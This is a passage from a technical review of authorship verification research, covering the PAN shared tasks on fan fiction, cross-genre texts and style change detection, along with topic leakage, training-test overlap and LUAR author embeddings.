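All the submissions were closed-set classifiers with a rule for rejecting doubtful cases, and none used deep learning. Several counted n-grams in distorted text, following Stamatatos. Van Halteren made the most direct attempt to deal with the change of fandom. That system first attributed the questioned stories it was most confident about, then trained a second classifier on them so that it could learn how the candidates write in the new fandom. It scored only 0.598. The method needs enough confident attributions for each candidate, which it may often not get with nine candidates and many outsiders.

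### Verification in 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the organisers switched to verification and planned three tasks of increasing difficulty. Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* that they wanted to supply much more data because few entries in earlier tasks had used neural networks. They drew the data from the English stories that Bischoff and colleagues had collected from fanfiction.net. Each text was about 21,000 characters long, several times the length of the 2019 stories.

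The large training set had 148,000 same-author pairs and 128,000 different-author pairs from 1,600 fandoms. A small version had 28,000 and 25,000 respectively. The two texts in a same-author pair always came from different fandoms. The texts in a different-author pair in the large set could share a fandom, and counts in a later study of the data imply that about 18% of these pairs did.

The 2020 test had 10,000 same-author pairs and 6,900 different-author pairs from 400 fandoms. The texts were new, but every author and fandom also appeared in the training data. In principle, a system could turn verification into attribution by recognising authors from the training data. The 2021 task kept the same training data but prevented this with a test set of 19,999 pairs whose authors and fandoms were all new. Every pair, including the different-author pairs, combined texts from two fandoms. PAN's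 *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) told participants to expect a considerably more difficult test.

Each system gave every pair a score between 0 and 1, with exactly 0.5 meaning "no answer". The organisers ranked systems by the mean of several measures. Besides AUC and F1, these included c@1, a form of accuracy that gives each unanswered pair partial credit equal to the share of all pairs the system got right. A verifier that gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 10 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered, has a c@1 of 0.80 plus 10 × 0.80 / 100, or 0.88. Guessing on the last ten would have given about 0.85. Another measure, F0.5u, puts more weight on getting same-author cases right and treats a missing answer as a failure to find a match. In 2021 the organisers added a fifth measure, based on the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

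A team led by Benedikt Boenninghoff won in both years, with official scores of 0.935 in 2020 and 0.9545 in 2021. These scores are not quite comparable because of the extra measure, so the table gives the mean of the four measures that both years shared.

| System and training set | 2020: known authors and fandoms | 2021: unseen authors and fandoms |
|---|---|---|
| Boenninghoff's team, large | 0.935 | 0.957 |
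| Weerasinghe and Greenstadt, large | 0.902 | 0.932 |
| Weerasinghe and Greenstadt, small | 0.862 | 0.928 |
| Baseline: similarity of character 4-grams, small | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Baseline: compression, small | 0.742 | 0.745 |

More training data usually helped. In 2021, every team that submitted a system in two versions, one trained on the small set and one on the large set, did better with the large set. In 2020, one team did slightly worse with the large set.

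Testing on one's own held-out data could also be misleading that year. A team using Longformer, a neural network for long texts, scored 0.963 overall on pairs it had held out from the large training set, but only 0.685 on the official test, below both baselines.

### How the winning system worked

The 2020 winner, which Boenninghoff, Rupp and colleagues describe in *Deep Bayes Factor Scoring for Authorship Verification* (2020), builds on their earlier network AdHominem. The network encodes characters into words, words into sentences, and sentences into one vector per text. Training pushes the distance between vectors below a lower threshold for same-author pairs and above a higher threshold for different-author pairs. The gap between the thresholds leaves some room for an author's writing to vary.

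A second stage turns the two vectors into a probability. It treats a text's vector *y* as the author's style *x* plus noise ε, where the noise includes the effect of topic:

$$y = x + \varepsilon$$

The stage learns how much styles vary between authors and how much texts vary around one author's style, and assumes that both follow a normal distribution. The score is then the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the vectors:

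$$\text{score}(y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2\mid\text{same author})}{p(y_1,y_2\mid\text{different authors})}$$

An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows why this can be better than a distance. Suppose authors' styles average 0 with a variance of 4, and each author's texts vary around their own style with a variance of 1. If both texts are at 0, the odds are only 1.7:1 in favour of a single author, because many authors write near the average. If both are at 4, the odds are 6.9:1, because few authors write like that. The distance between the texts is zero in both cases. If one text is at 2 and the other at −2, the odds are about 15:1 against a single author.

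To reduce the influence of topic, Boenninghoff and colleagues replaced rare words and characters with a placeholder, which removes many names. They also broke up the supplied pairs and formed new ones in every round of training, so that each text was paired with different texts. Their system gave no answer when the average probability from several trained networks was close to 0.5.

The 2021 version, *O2D2* (Boenninghoff, Nickel and Kolossa, 2021), adds a layer that learns how often the Bayes factor stage is wrong and adjusts its probabilities. It also adds the "out-of-distribution detector" that gives the paper its name and decides when to abstain. This is a small network trained on authors and fandoms that the verifier has not seen, to predict whether the verifier got a pair wrong or gave it a probability near 0.5. Despite its name, the detector therefore predicts mistakes, and an unfamiliar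 topic is only one possible cause of a mistake. The final system used 21 copies of the whole model. If most of them voted to abstain, it gave no answer. Otherwise it averaged the probabilities from the copies that did not abstain.

On the team's own validation pairs, the detector made the system abstain in 9% of cases. This raised c@1 from 92.5 to 94.8 and F1 from 90.9 to 94.5, on a scale of 100, but lowered F0.5u from 92.1 to 90.0. AUC hardly changed, going from 97.8 to 97.7. The detector made the system's answers more reliable but did not improve its ranking of pairs, which is useful if a human expert can examine the 9% left unanswered.

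The team also trained a separate classifier to judge, from the network's representations of two texts, whether they shared a fandom. It was right about 55% of the time, and Boenninghoff and colleagues concluded that the representations were nearly free of topic. But their system's overall score still varied with fandom, from 98.0 when same-author pairs shared a fandom and different-author pairs did not, to 92.8 when the reverse was true. Part of that gap may come from real differences in style between fandoms.

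### Why scores rose on the harder test

Better systems account for part of the rise in 2021. The winner had a new calibration layer, a detector and a larger ensemble. But *Feature Vector Difference based Authorship* (2021) describes the second system in the table as the previous year's model with minor improvements, and that system's score with the small training set rose by almost seven points. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (Brad, Manolache and colleagues, 2021) also points out that models from 2020 did better on the new test than on the old one. Those models had not changed, so the new test must have been easier for them.

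One candidate is the choice of different-author pairs. Those from a single fandom are hard negatives, and the 2021 test contained none. Boenninghoff and colleagues gave this as the reason an early version of their system scored slightly higher on the 2021 test than on their own validation set, where all the different-author pairs shared a fandom. In their breakdown by type of pair, with same-author pairs always from two fandoms, the overall score was 92.8 when different-author pairs shared a fandom and 94.3 when they did not.

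That effect is probably too small to explain the whole rise. If the 2020 test had the same mix as the training data, only about 18% of its different-author pairs shared a fandom, and removing them should have added roughly 0.3 points. This fits the two baselines, which gained 0.6 and 0.3 points. The winner gained more than two points, so most of its gain probably came from its new components.

The baselines also suggest that the 2021 test was about as hard as the 2020 one for a method that simply compares two texts. Such a method doesn't learn about particular authors, so unseen authors don't make it less accurate. More surprisingly, trained networks did not do worse either. They may have learned features of style that work for anyone who writes fan fiction, or the "unseen" fandoms may have been similar enough to those in the training data that the networks could still rely partly on topic.

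### Topic in the organisers' own analysis

In 2020, the organisers looked for the influence of topic. They kept only the nouns, adjectives and verbs of each text, used a statistical model to describe the text as a mixture of 150 topics, and compared the mixtures within each test pair. Same-author pairs were more alike in topic than different-author pairs, even though the two texts in a same-author pair always came from different fandoms. People who write about romance or sword fights in one fandom tend to write about them in others too.

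Topic similarity also correlated with the systems' answers, explaining about 16% of the variation in their average score. That alone doesn't prove that the systems relied on topic. Pairs with similar topics are more often by the same author, so even a verifier that used only style would give them higher scores.

The errors are better evidence. Different-author pairs that the combined systems wrongly accepted were more alike in topic than those they rightly rejected, and same-author pairs that they wrongly rejected were less alike than those they accepted. Kestemont and colleagues concluded that dependence on topic was one of the main causes of misclassification. They still thought that large-scale verification can and even should make some use of topic, since authors do return to the same subjects, as long as a system doesn't rely on it too much. That is reasonable advice for someone who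 wants the most correct answers on similar data, but it is risky for an investigator comparing texts that a suspect may have written on different topics.

### New splits and the part played by names

Brad and colleagues wanted to know which kind of unfamiliarity hurts performance, but the official test data were hidden, and they estimated that running their BERT model on TIRA would take about 1,200 hours. So they split the large training set into new training and test sets in five ways.

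| Split | Rule for the test set | O2D2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Authors and fandoms seen in training, with minor exceptions | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| "Clopen" | As above for same-author pairs; different-author pairs assigned at random | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Unseen authors | Nearly all authors new, most fandoms seen | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| Unseen fandoms | All fandoms new, some authors seen | 95.1 | 91.6 |
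| All unseen | Authors and fandoms both new | 67.5 | 88.7 |

The scores are the mean of the four 2020 measures, out of 100. BERT compared pieces of up to 256 tokens from each text and averaged the results over all pieces. It lost about seven points between the closed split and the hardest one. This loss is moderate, but it shows that unfamiliar authors and fandoms do make a difference, contrary to what the official tests suggested. Both systems scored lower with new authors than with new fandoms.

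O2D2 scored 67.5 on this split, compared with its official score of 95.5 on unseen authors and fandoms. Its AUC on this split was still 89.5, but its F1 was only 45.0, so it could rank most pairs correctly but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Brad and colleagues suspect the calibration step. They also ran the published code with its default settings, and it scored 80.6 on their validation data, so the drop to 67.5 has more to do with calibration than with style.

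The splits also differ in more than whether the authors and fandoms are new. Keeping fandoms apart meant discarding about 110,000 training pairs, so some of the drop in scores with unseen fandoms may come from having less data. The hardest split used newly sampled pairs, and about half of the different-author pairs in its training set shared a fandom, compared with about a quarter in its test set. In the other test sets, the share was about 6% in the closed split, 18% with unseen fandoms and 32% with unseen authors. The lower scores with unseen authors may therefore be partly due to harder pairs.

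To see which words BERT relied on, Brad and colleagues used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision. In their examples, the model trained on the closed split gave the most weight to names such as "serena" and "russell", while the model trained with separate fandoms gave them less. A few examples cannot show how common this was, so they also replaced each name with its type, so that "Wolverine" became "person", and retrained.

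On the small version of the hardest split, removing names raised BERT's overall score from 81.7 to 83.1. It also raised the score of a second network, CharacterBERT, from 71.0 to 73.6, but only because its F1 rose by 21 points. CharacterBERT became worse at ranking pairs, with its AUC falling from 89.0 to 84.4.

Removing character names helped more outside fan fiction. Brad and colleagues built a small test called DarkReddit from a forum about the darknet, with texts about one ninth as long as the PAN ones. On this test, the BERT model trained on fan fiction with names scored 67.0, and the one trained without them scored 72.6. AUC rose from 83.0 to 86.4. Character names are of little use for recognising the author of a forum post, so training with them probably led the network to rely on the wrong features. Even the better model scored far below the high results reported on the PAN data.

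### Leakage between fandoms

Fandoms with different labels often share content, so splitting a dataset by label does not reliably separate topics. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) show this in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. When they drew fandoms at random from the PAN data and split them into training and test sets, related fandoms could be separated, such as *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie*, *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*, or *Batman* and *DC Superheroes*. They call this topic leakage, meaning that supposedly new test topics share information with training topics. A model could then get good results by relying on characters and places that appeared in its training data.

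Their remedy is a way of choosing fandoms, which they call Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling, or HITS. It works as follows.

1. A pretrained network called Sentence-BERT turns every text into a vector that represents its meaning. The average over all texts in a fandom represents the fandom.
2. The selection starts with the fandom that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. For every remaining fandom *i*, the method computes its similarity to each fandom already selected. Its leakage score is the mean of these similarities times the largest of them:

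$$l_i=\text{mean}(S_i)\times\max(S_i)$$

4. The fandom with the lowest leakage score joins the selection, and step 3 repeats until the selection has the desired size. The method discards the rest.

The maximum catches near-duplicates. Suppose two fandoms are already selected. Candidate P has similarities of 0.95 and 0.55 to them, and candidate Q has 0.78 and 0.76. P has the lower mean, 0.75 against 0.77, but it is almost a copy of one selected fandom. Its leakage score is 0.71 and Q's is 0.60, so Q is selected.

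Sawatphol and colleagues selected 70 fandoms in this way and drew five random sets of 70 for comparison. They divided each collection into ten parts by fandom and tested on each part in turn. The highest similarity between a training fandom and a test fandom averaged 0.86 with HITS and 0.92 with the random sets.

They also built TopicFit, a model that should fail on new topics. It does the opposite of text distortion, masking the most frequent words and keeping the rest, so "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" becomes "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden" with asterisks in between. It then compares the remaining words in the two texts.

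| Model | AUC, random fandoms | AUC, HITS | Overall, random fandoms | Overall, HITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicFit (content words only) | 0.961 | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Character n-grams | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Compression | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR (author embeddings) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| O2D2 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

In the audit, a model without function words reached an AUC of 0.95, so a high score on data labelled cross-topic does not by itself show that a verifier has learned style. HITS lowered TopicFit's AUC by only about one point, probably because TopicFit compares two texts directly and so can work in a completely new fandom as long as same-author pairs share more content words than different-author pairs. HITS changes which fandoms are in the data but does not make the two kinds of pair equally similar in content.

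The figure of 0.95 does not measure how much of PAN's results topic explains, for two reasons. Less common words reflect style as well as topic, since one writer's characters "smirk" where another's "grin". The pairs in this study were also much easier than the official ones. PAN's character n-gram baseline, which Sawatphol and colleagues used, had an AUC of 0.80 on the official 2021 test and 0.96 here, and the compression method went from 0.79 to 0.98. A content-only model would presumably have done much worse on the official test too.

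Sawatphol and colleagues put more weight on rankings. They ranked the five models on each of the ten parts and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement averaged 0.92 with HITS and between 0.81 and 0.89 for the random sets, where 1 is perfect agreement. With HITS, character n-grams usually came first and compression second. In the random sets, the order of those two depended on the random draw, so someone choosing between them on a single random split could easily have picked either.

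The improvement is real but fragile. O2D2 came last in every part of every dataset, so only the other four models could change places. The agreement also depended on the settings. It fell to 0.84 with 100 fandoms, and to 0.78 or 0.65 when Sawatphol and colleagues represented the fandoms with older topic models instead of Sentence-BERT. Those last two figures are lower than for any of the random sets. A stable ranking can also be wrong if the same shortcut works in every part of the test.

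They also released the two kinds of dataset as a benchmark, RAVEN, which is meant to measure a model's reliance on topic by how much its score drops from random fandoms to HITS. Their results raise a doubt about this measure. TopicFit, which sees only content words, lost 0.022 in overall score. O2D2 lost 0.023, but its scores varied so much between parts of the data that the loss may be noise. A large drop may therefore reflect instability with little training data, and a model that matches content within pairs can still show a small one.

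### How far the near-ceiling scores reach

In 2020 the PAN organisers wrote that the field might be approaching a solution to closed-set verification, but warned that dependence on topic was still a problem. Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Overview of the cross-domain authorship verification task at PAN 2021* that large-scale open-set verification is not necessarily harder than closed-set verification, but limited the claim to "this specific text variety".

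Within that limit, the 2021 result is strong. The winning system scored a c@1 of 0.95 on pairs of long stories by people absent from its training data. None of the audits suggests that topic alone could produce this score. The two stories in an official pair always came from different fandoms, the simple baselines stayed near 0.75 overall, and Brad and colleagues' BERT model still scored 88.7 with new authors, new fandoms and many different-author pairs from a single fandom. The systems had learned something about how people write fan fiction that carried over to new writers.

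Scores this high also make systems hard to compare, especially when some labels may be wrong. Brad and colleagues note that one person can publish under several names, so that a same-author pair is labelled as different-author, and that several people can share an account. A system loses points when it answers a mislabelled pair correctly.

The fandom test may also have been mild. In a 2019 study that Wang cites, Halvani and colleagues tested twelve verification methods on texts with mismatched topics, and all performed near chance. The data and methods differ from PAN's, so the contrast is weak evidence about any one system. But two pieces of fan fiction from different fandoms are still both stories with dialogue and description, written by amateurs for the same website. None of the four tasks involved matching a story with an email or an essay, and PAN did not introduce pairs of different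 kinds of text until 2022.

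## The PAN tasks on emails, essays, messages and speech

For its 2022 verification task, PAN stopped using fan fiction and asked whether, for example, an essay and a set of text messages had the same author. The texts, taken from the Aston 100 Idiolects Corpus, came from 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than guessing.

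### Pairs that cross genres

The 2022 task used essays, emails, text messages and business memos. The two texts in a pair always came from different genres (the organisers say "discourse types"). In each of the six genre combinations, half of the pairs had a single author, so knowing the genres did not help to predict the answer. The training pairs came from 56 people and the test pairs from 56 others.

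Single emails and text messages are short, so the organisers joined consecutive emails into samples of at least 2,000 characters and text messages into samples of at least 500. In the test set, essays averaged about 10,100 characters, email samples 2,300, memos 1,000 and text-message samples 600, compared with about 21,000 for the fan fiction. The organisers also replaced names of people and places with tags but did not restrict the topics.

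The 2023 task kept the essays and emails and replaced the other two genres with interviews and transcribed speech. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a same-author pair. In the interview, a student talks about porridge and pancakes, with plenty of "erm" and "like". In the emails, the same student confirms an appointment and asks how to appeal against a grade.

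### Results close to guessing

Seven teams took part in 2022 and eleven in 2023. Most built on pretrained language models such as BERT. The best 2022 entry, by Najafi and Tavan, combined the T5 language model with information about punctuation and parts of speech. Martinez-Galicia's team represented each text as a graph of its grammar. In 2023, the two highest-ranked teams, led by Ibrahim and Guo, trained author embeddings based on BERT.

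The overall score is the mean of the same five measures as in 2021. The organisers also ran the two leading 2022 entries on the 2023 test without retraining them. For teams with several entries, the table shows the entry with the highest overall score.

| System | AUC, 2022 | Overall, 2022 | AUC, 2023 | Overall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim's team | – | – | 0.616 | 0.623 |
| Guo's team | – | – | 0.581 | 0.614 |
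| Petropoulos | – | – | 0.526 | 0.591 |
| Najafi and Tavan | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.601 | 0.555 |
| Martinez-Galicia's team | 0.512 | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.589 |
| Baseline: similarity of character 4-grams | 0.546 | 0.600 | 0.516 | 0.595 |
| Baseline: compression | 0.541 | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.402 |
| A score of 0.51 for every pair | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.594 |

The last row shows what a program would score if it ignored the texts and always rated "same author" as very slightly more likely. It would get half the pairs right, but its F1 of 0.67 and Brier measure of 0.75 would bring its average to 0.594, higher than every 2022 entry. The baseline that beat all the entries did almost the same thing, answering "same author" for 9,199 of the 10,478 test pairs and "different authors" for only 17. A program that always rated "different authors" as very slightly more likely would have scored 0.350, the same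 as the lowest-ranked team.

An overall score around 0.6 therefore does not show skill on this test, and AUC is the better guide. The highest AUC in 2022 was 0.598. Petropoulos's AUC of 0.526 in 2023 was barely above chance, and Wang lists it, rounded to 0.53, among the field's under-reported negative findings. Petropoulos was the only entrant in either year to train separate models for different kinds of text, one for writing and one for speech. The 2022 organisers had called separate models for each combination of genres the obvious next step.

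When the organisers ran the winning system from the 2021 fan-fiction task on the 2022 test, its overall score fell from 0.9545 to 0.310, and it labelled 10 of the 10,478 pairs "same author". Two other leading systems from 2021 scored 0.360 and 0.306. A misplaced cut-off explains part of the drop, since the systems classified nearly all pairs that crossed genres as the work of different authors. But a new cut-off would not have made them accurate, because their AUCs were between 0.488 and 0.538.

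### Overlap between training and test texts

The official winner in 2023 owes its position to overlap. The next table breaks the overall scores down by combination of genres.

| Pair | Share of test pairs | Ibrahim's team | Guo's team | Petropoulos | Character 4-grams | Najafi and Tavan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay and email | 17% | 0.888 | 0.640 | 0.512 | 0.595 | 0.918 |
| Interview and speech | 6% | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.612 | 0.606 | 0.575 |
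| Essay and speech | 2% | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.588 | 0.570 | 0.497 |
| Essay and interview | 10% | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.482 |
| Email and speech | 11% | 0.584 | 0.607 | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.473 |
| Interview and email | 54% | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.423 |

The system from Ibrahim's team scored 0.888 on essays and emails but 0.535 on interviews and emails. Stamatatos and colleagues found that the essay–email pairs in the 2023 test were already in the 2022 training set, which Ibrahim's team had added to its training data, so the gap doesn't show that speech is much harder to match than writing. Guo's team, which had not added those pairs, scored 0.640 and 0.613 on the same two combinations.

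Najafi and Tavan's system scored 0.573 in the 2022 test on essay–email pairs by people who were not in its training data. The same system scored 0.918 on the 2023 essay–email pairs, which were in its training data. Training on those pairs did not carry over to other genres. The system scored 0.423 on interviews and emails, even though its training data included emails by the people in the test.

Without the essay–email pairs, the official winner, Ibrahim's team, would have finished behind the character 4-gram baseline. The average of the remaining scores, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 0.56 for Ibrahim's team, 0.60 for the baseline and 0.61 for Guo's team.

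The overlap also affects the organisers' conclusion that, averaged over all entries, pairs mixing writing with speech were harder than pairs within writing or within speech. Without the three entries from Ibrahim's team, the average is 0.525 for essays and emails and 0.527 for interviews and emails. Pairs of interviews and speech still score slightly higher, at 0.549. The 2023 results therefore give little reason to think that moving from writing to speech is much harder than moving from essays to emails, perhaps because scores were already too low to fall much further.

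Overlap raised some scores, so it cannot explain why the others were low. The remaining possible explanations are the length of the texts, the small number of training authors and the change of genre.

### Short texts

Stamatatos and colleagues call text length a crucial factor. They point out that overall scores in 2022 were lowest for memos paired with text messages, the two shortest genres. The AUC scores followed a different pattern.

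| Pair in the 2022 test | Average lengths in characters | AUC, Najafi and Tavan | AUC, character 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and text messages | 2,323 and 601 | 0.613 | 0.585 |
| Memo and email | 1,042 and 2,323 | 0.606 | 0.509 |
| Memo and text messages | 1,042 and 601 | 0.582 | 0.525 |
| Essay and email | 10,117 and 2,323 | 0.570 | 0.514 |
| Essay and text messages | 10,117 and 601 | 0.568 | 0.540 |
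| Essay and memo | 10,117 and 1,042 | 0.545 | 0.474 |

Both methods did better on emails and text messages than on essays and emails, even though essays are longer than text messages, which suggests that length was not the main problem. Long essays might not have helped Najafi and Tavan because language models of that period could read only a limited amount of text at once, but the 4-gram baseline has no such limit. Emails and text messages may be closer in style, since both are addressed to a particular person. The figure for essays and memos is the least reliable because it is based on only 186 pairs.

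The 2023 test contained no text messages or memos, and its shortest genre averaged over 2,300 characters, yet the baseline's AUC was slightly lower than in 2022. Texts of that length can be enough when both texts in a pair belong to the same genre. The DarkReddit posts that Brad and colleagues used were also roughly 2,300 characters long, and a network trained on fan fiction reached an AUC of 0.86 on them. Forum users may return to the same subjects, which would make those pairs easier, but the gap between 0.86 and about 0.55 is large.

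Length probably still matters when the texts differ in genre. The classifier that did fairly well on new genres in the 2009 student experiment was trained on thousands of words by each student in each of five other genres, while a PAN verifier had only two samples to compare, each in a different genre.

### Few training authors

Fifty-six people are very few for training a neural network. The 8,836 training pairs of 2023 make the dataset look larger than it is, because they reuse fewer than 900 distinct texts. Stamatatos and colleagues suggest that the training set may have been too small for deep learning. Najafi and Tavan's score jumped from 0.573 to 0.918 on familiar pairs, as one would expect if their network had memorised its training texts.

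But a shortage of training data can't explain most of the drop. The 4-gram baseline learns little from the training texts beyond a list of common character sequences and two cut-offs, yet its AUC fell from 0.80 on the 2021 fan fiction to 0.546 on the 2022 pairs and 0.516 on the 2023 pairs. The 2021 systems did no better despite training on far more data, though that data consisted only of pairs of stories. Neither test could show whether training on thousands of authors who each wrote in several genres would solve the problem.

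The small number of test authors also makes the rankings uncertain. The 9,656 test pairs in 2023 came from only 56 people, so the results for different pairs are not independent. A difference of two or three points between systems could easily disappear if the test used 56 different people.

### The change of genre

The change of genre is the best remaining explanation, and it fits the fact that the fan-fiction systems failed by rejecting nearly every true match. But PAN also changed other things. Tags replaced the names in the Aston texts, so systems probably got less help from topic than they had with fan fiction. The Aston writers were also close in age and mostly women (45 of the 56 in the 2022 test), which may make them harder to tell apart than fan-fiction writers.

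Both PAN tests contained only cross-genre pairs. A test of the same 112 people on pairs from one genre, such as two sets of emails, is missing. High scores on that test would show that these writers can be told apart in texts of this length and that crossing genres causes the failure.

### After 2023

PAN has not run a verification task on human authors since then. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the detection of AI-generated text, a task that began in 2024, as the successor to the verification series. In the programme in PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026), verification appears only in an invited talk on the impostors method.

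In the task that still deals with human style, participants must find where the author changes within a document. According to PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026), documents in the early editions covered such varied topics that a change of topic could reveal a change of author. Since 2023 the organisers have therefore supplied three sets of documents. Easy documents cover many topics, medium ones vary less, and hard ones keep to a single topic. Participants looked for changes between paragraphs in the 2023 and 2024 editions, and in later editions they check every pair of neighbouring sentences.

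Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, assembled the documents from Reddit posts about world news, politics, history and legal advice. They controlled how similar neighbouring sentences were in both topic and style. The three difficulty levels therefore differ in style as well as topic, and sentences in the hard documents are alike in both.

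The best official F1 scores in 2025 were 0.959 on easy documents, 0.825 on medium and 0.830 on hard, each by a different team. A program that never reported a change scored about 0.44. In 2024, when systems compared whole paragraphs, the best scores were 0.991, 0.887 and 0.863.

In 2026 the organisers switched to fan fiction, which let them use longer, more coherent excerpts. Sung, Li and colleagues tested the same three kinds of system on both editions in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026). Two were their own versions of the leading 2025 entries, built on a language model called DeBERTa, and the third combined DeBERTa with author embeddings.

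| System | 2025 easy | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 easy | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with a classifier | 0.958 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| DeBERTa with contrastive training | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.980 | 0.550 | 0.489 |
| DeBERTa with author embeddings | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

The 2025 figures come from the official test set and the 2026 figures from the validation set. Sung and colleagues also used the validation set to choose the cut-off and the best version of each network, so the 2026 scores are probably somewhat too high. Scores on medium and hard documents still fell, even though the 2026 training set had about ten times as many sentences.

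Sung and colleagues suspect a shortcut in the Reddit data. Several changes of author in their examples come at replies such as "Yup", "Exactly" and "Yeah". A system that learned these words could find a change without comparing styles, even when the topic stayed the same. Stories rarely contain such replies. The shortcut would help explain why the 2025 systems did as well on hard documents as on medium ones, but a few examples cannot show how often it happened. The 2026 documents are also several times longer, so the fall in scores may have other causes.

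Topic variety still makes a large difference in the new data. The best system found every change in the easy documents, where topics vary, and scored 0.718 and 0.769 on the other two sets. Medium documents were harder than hard ones for two of the three systems, so the official levels do not reliably measure difficulty. The question from 2022 and 2023 also remains open, because the authors in each document all write the same kind of text.

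## Author embeddings trained on Reddit, product reviews and fan fiction

The PAN verifiers that failed across genres were trained on writing by only 56 people. Author embeddings can be trained on text from websites, which hold writing by millions of people, already labelled with usernames. They have worked well on some new platforms and badly on others, depending largely on which texts the network had to tell apart during training.

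### How contrastive training works

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) describes LUAR, an embedding model that many later studies use as a point of comparison. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Pick 128 authors at random and take two samples of writing by each. A sample is a set of short excerpts from up to 16 of the author's posts or reviews.
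2. Turn each of the 256 samples into a vector. The network starts out as Sentence-BERT, so at first the vectors mostly reflect meaning.
3. For every sample *i*, measure its cosine similarity *s* to each of the other 255 samples, and convert the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

4. Adjust the network so that the other sample by the same author gets a larger share. This pulls the author's two vectors together and pushes other people's vectors away.

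The constant τ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity have a large effect. Suppose a sample has a similarity of 0.60 to its author's other sample, 0.59 to a stranger's and 0.50 to a second stranger's. With only these three, the shares are 73%, 27% and 0.003%. Training pushes each stranger's vector in proportion to its share, so nearly all of the push goes to the first stranger's. The second stranger's sample contributes almost nothing to training because the network already separates it from the author's. Samples from strangers who write about other subjects can soon contribute just as little.

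### Which training data transferred

Rivera Soto and colleagues trained one network on Reddit comments by a million people, one on Amazon reviews by 100,000 people, and one on fan fiction by about 25,000 people, taken from PAN's 2020 training set. They then tested each network on new authors from all three sites. The table gives Success@8 in per cent. The last column shows a simple baseline that compares word counts, giving more weight to rarer words, and uses training data from the same site as the test.

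| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 31.4 |

The pools differ between sites, so only scores in the same row are comparable. On both Amazon and fan fiction, the Reddit network achieved more than 80% of the score of the network trained on that site. By the same measure, the Amazon network achieved 71% on fan fiction but only 36% on Reddit. The fan-fiction network transferred worst, and on Reddit it was hardly better than counting words.

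Reddit's advantage comes partly from its size. When Rivera Soto and colleagues cut the Reddit training set to 100,000 authors, the model's score on fan fiction fell to 36.7%, about the same as that of the model trained on Amazon reviews. But enlarging the Amazon set to 250,000 authors and then to 500,000 raised the score by only about 1% each time. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that Reddit users write about a wider range of topics, so adding users forces the network to rely on style. Their evidence for this is indirect. LUAR scored six times as high as word counts on Reddit, less than three times as high on Amazon and less than twice as high on fan fiction, which suggests that topic is a weaker clue to who wrote a Reddit comment.

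The training sets in this experiment differ in authors, topics and amount of text as well as in the kind of writing, and nobody is known to appear on two platforms. Differences in the scores therefore can't be attributed to any one of these factors. Each test also compares texts from the same platform, so the results don't show that LUAR could match a person's product reviews to their Reddit comments.

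The same confound can also harm training. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained networks on two sites at once, filling half of each batch from each site. For any author in a batch, about half of the other authors then came from the other site, and the network could tell them apart by site alone. This may be why adding fan fiction to the Reddit data lowered the score on Amazon from 68.9% to 53.5%. *Layered Insights* (2025) shows that the drop was avoidable. Its version of LUAR uses all of the network's layers instead of only the last one, and it scored 69.4% after training on the same two sites.

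Later tests confirm that Reddit training carries over to other sites. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) compared seven neural models and found that the Reddit-trained LUAR was the best on both Reddit and Amazon and competitive on fan fiction. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR does much better on blogs when it has more text, with an AUC of 0.76 when it compares single posts and 0.96 when it compares sets of five.

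### Strangers from the same conversation

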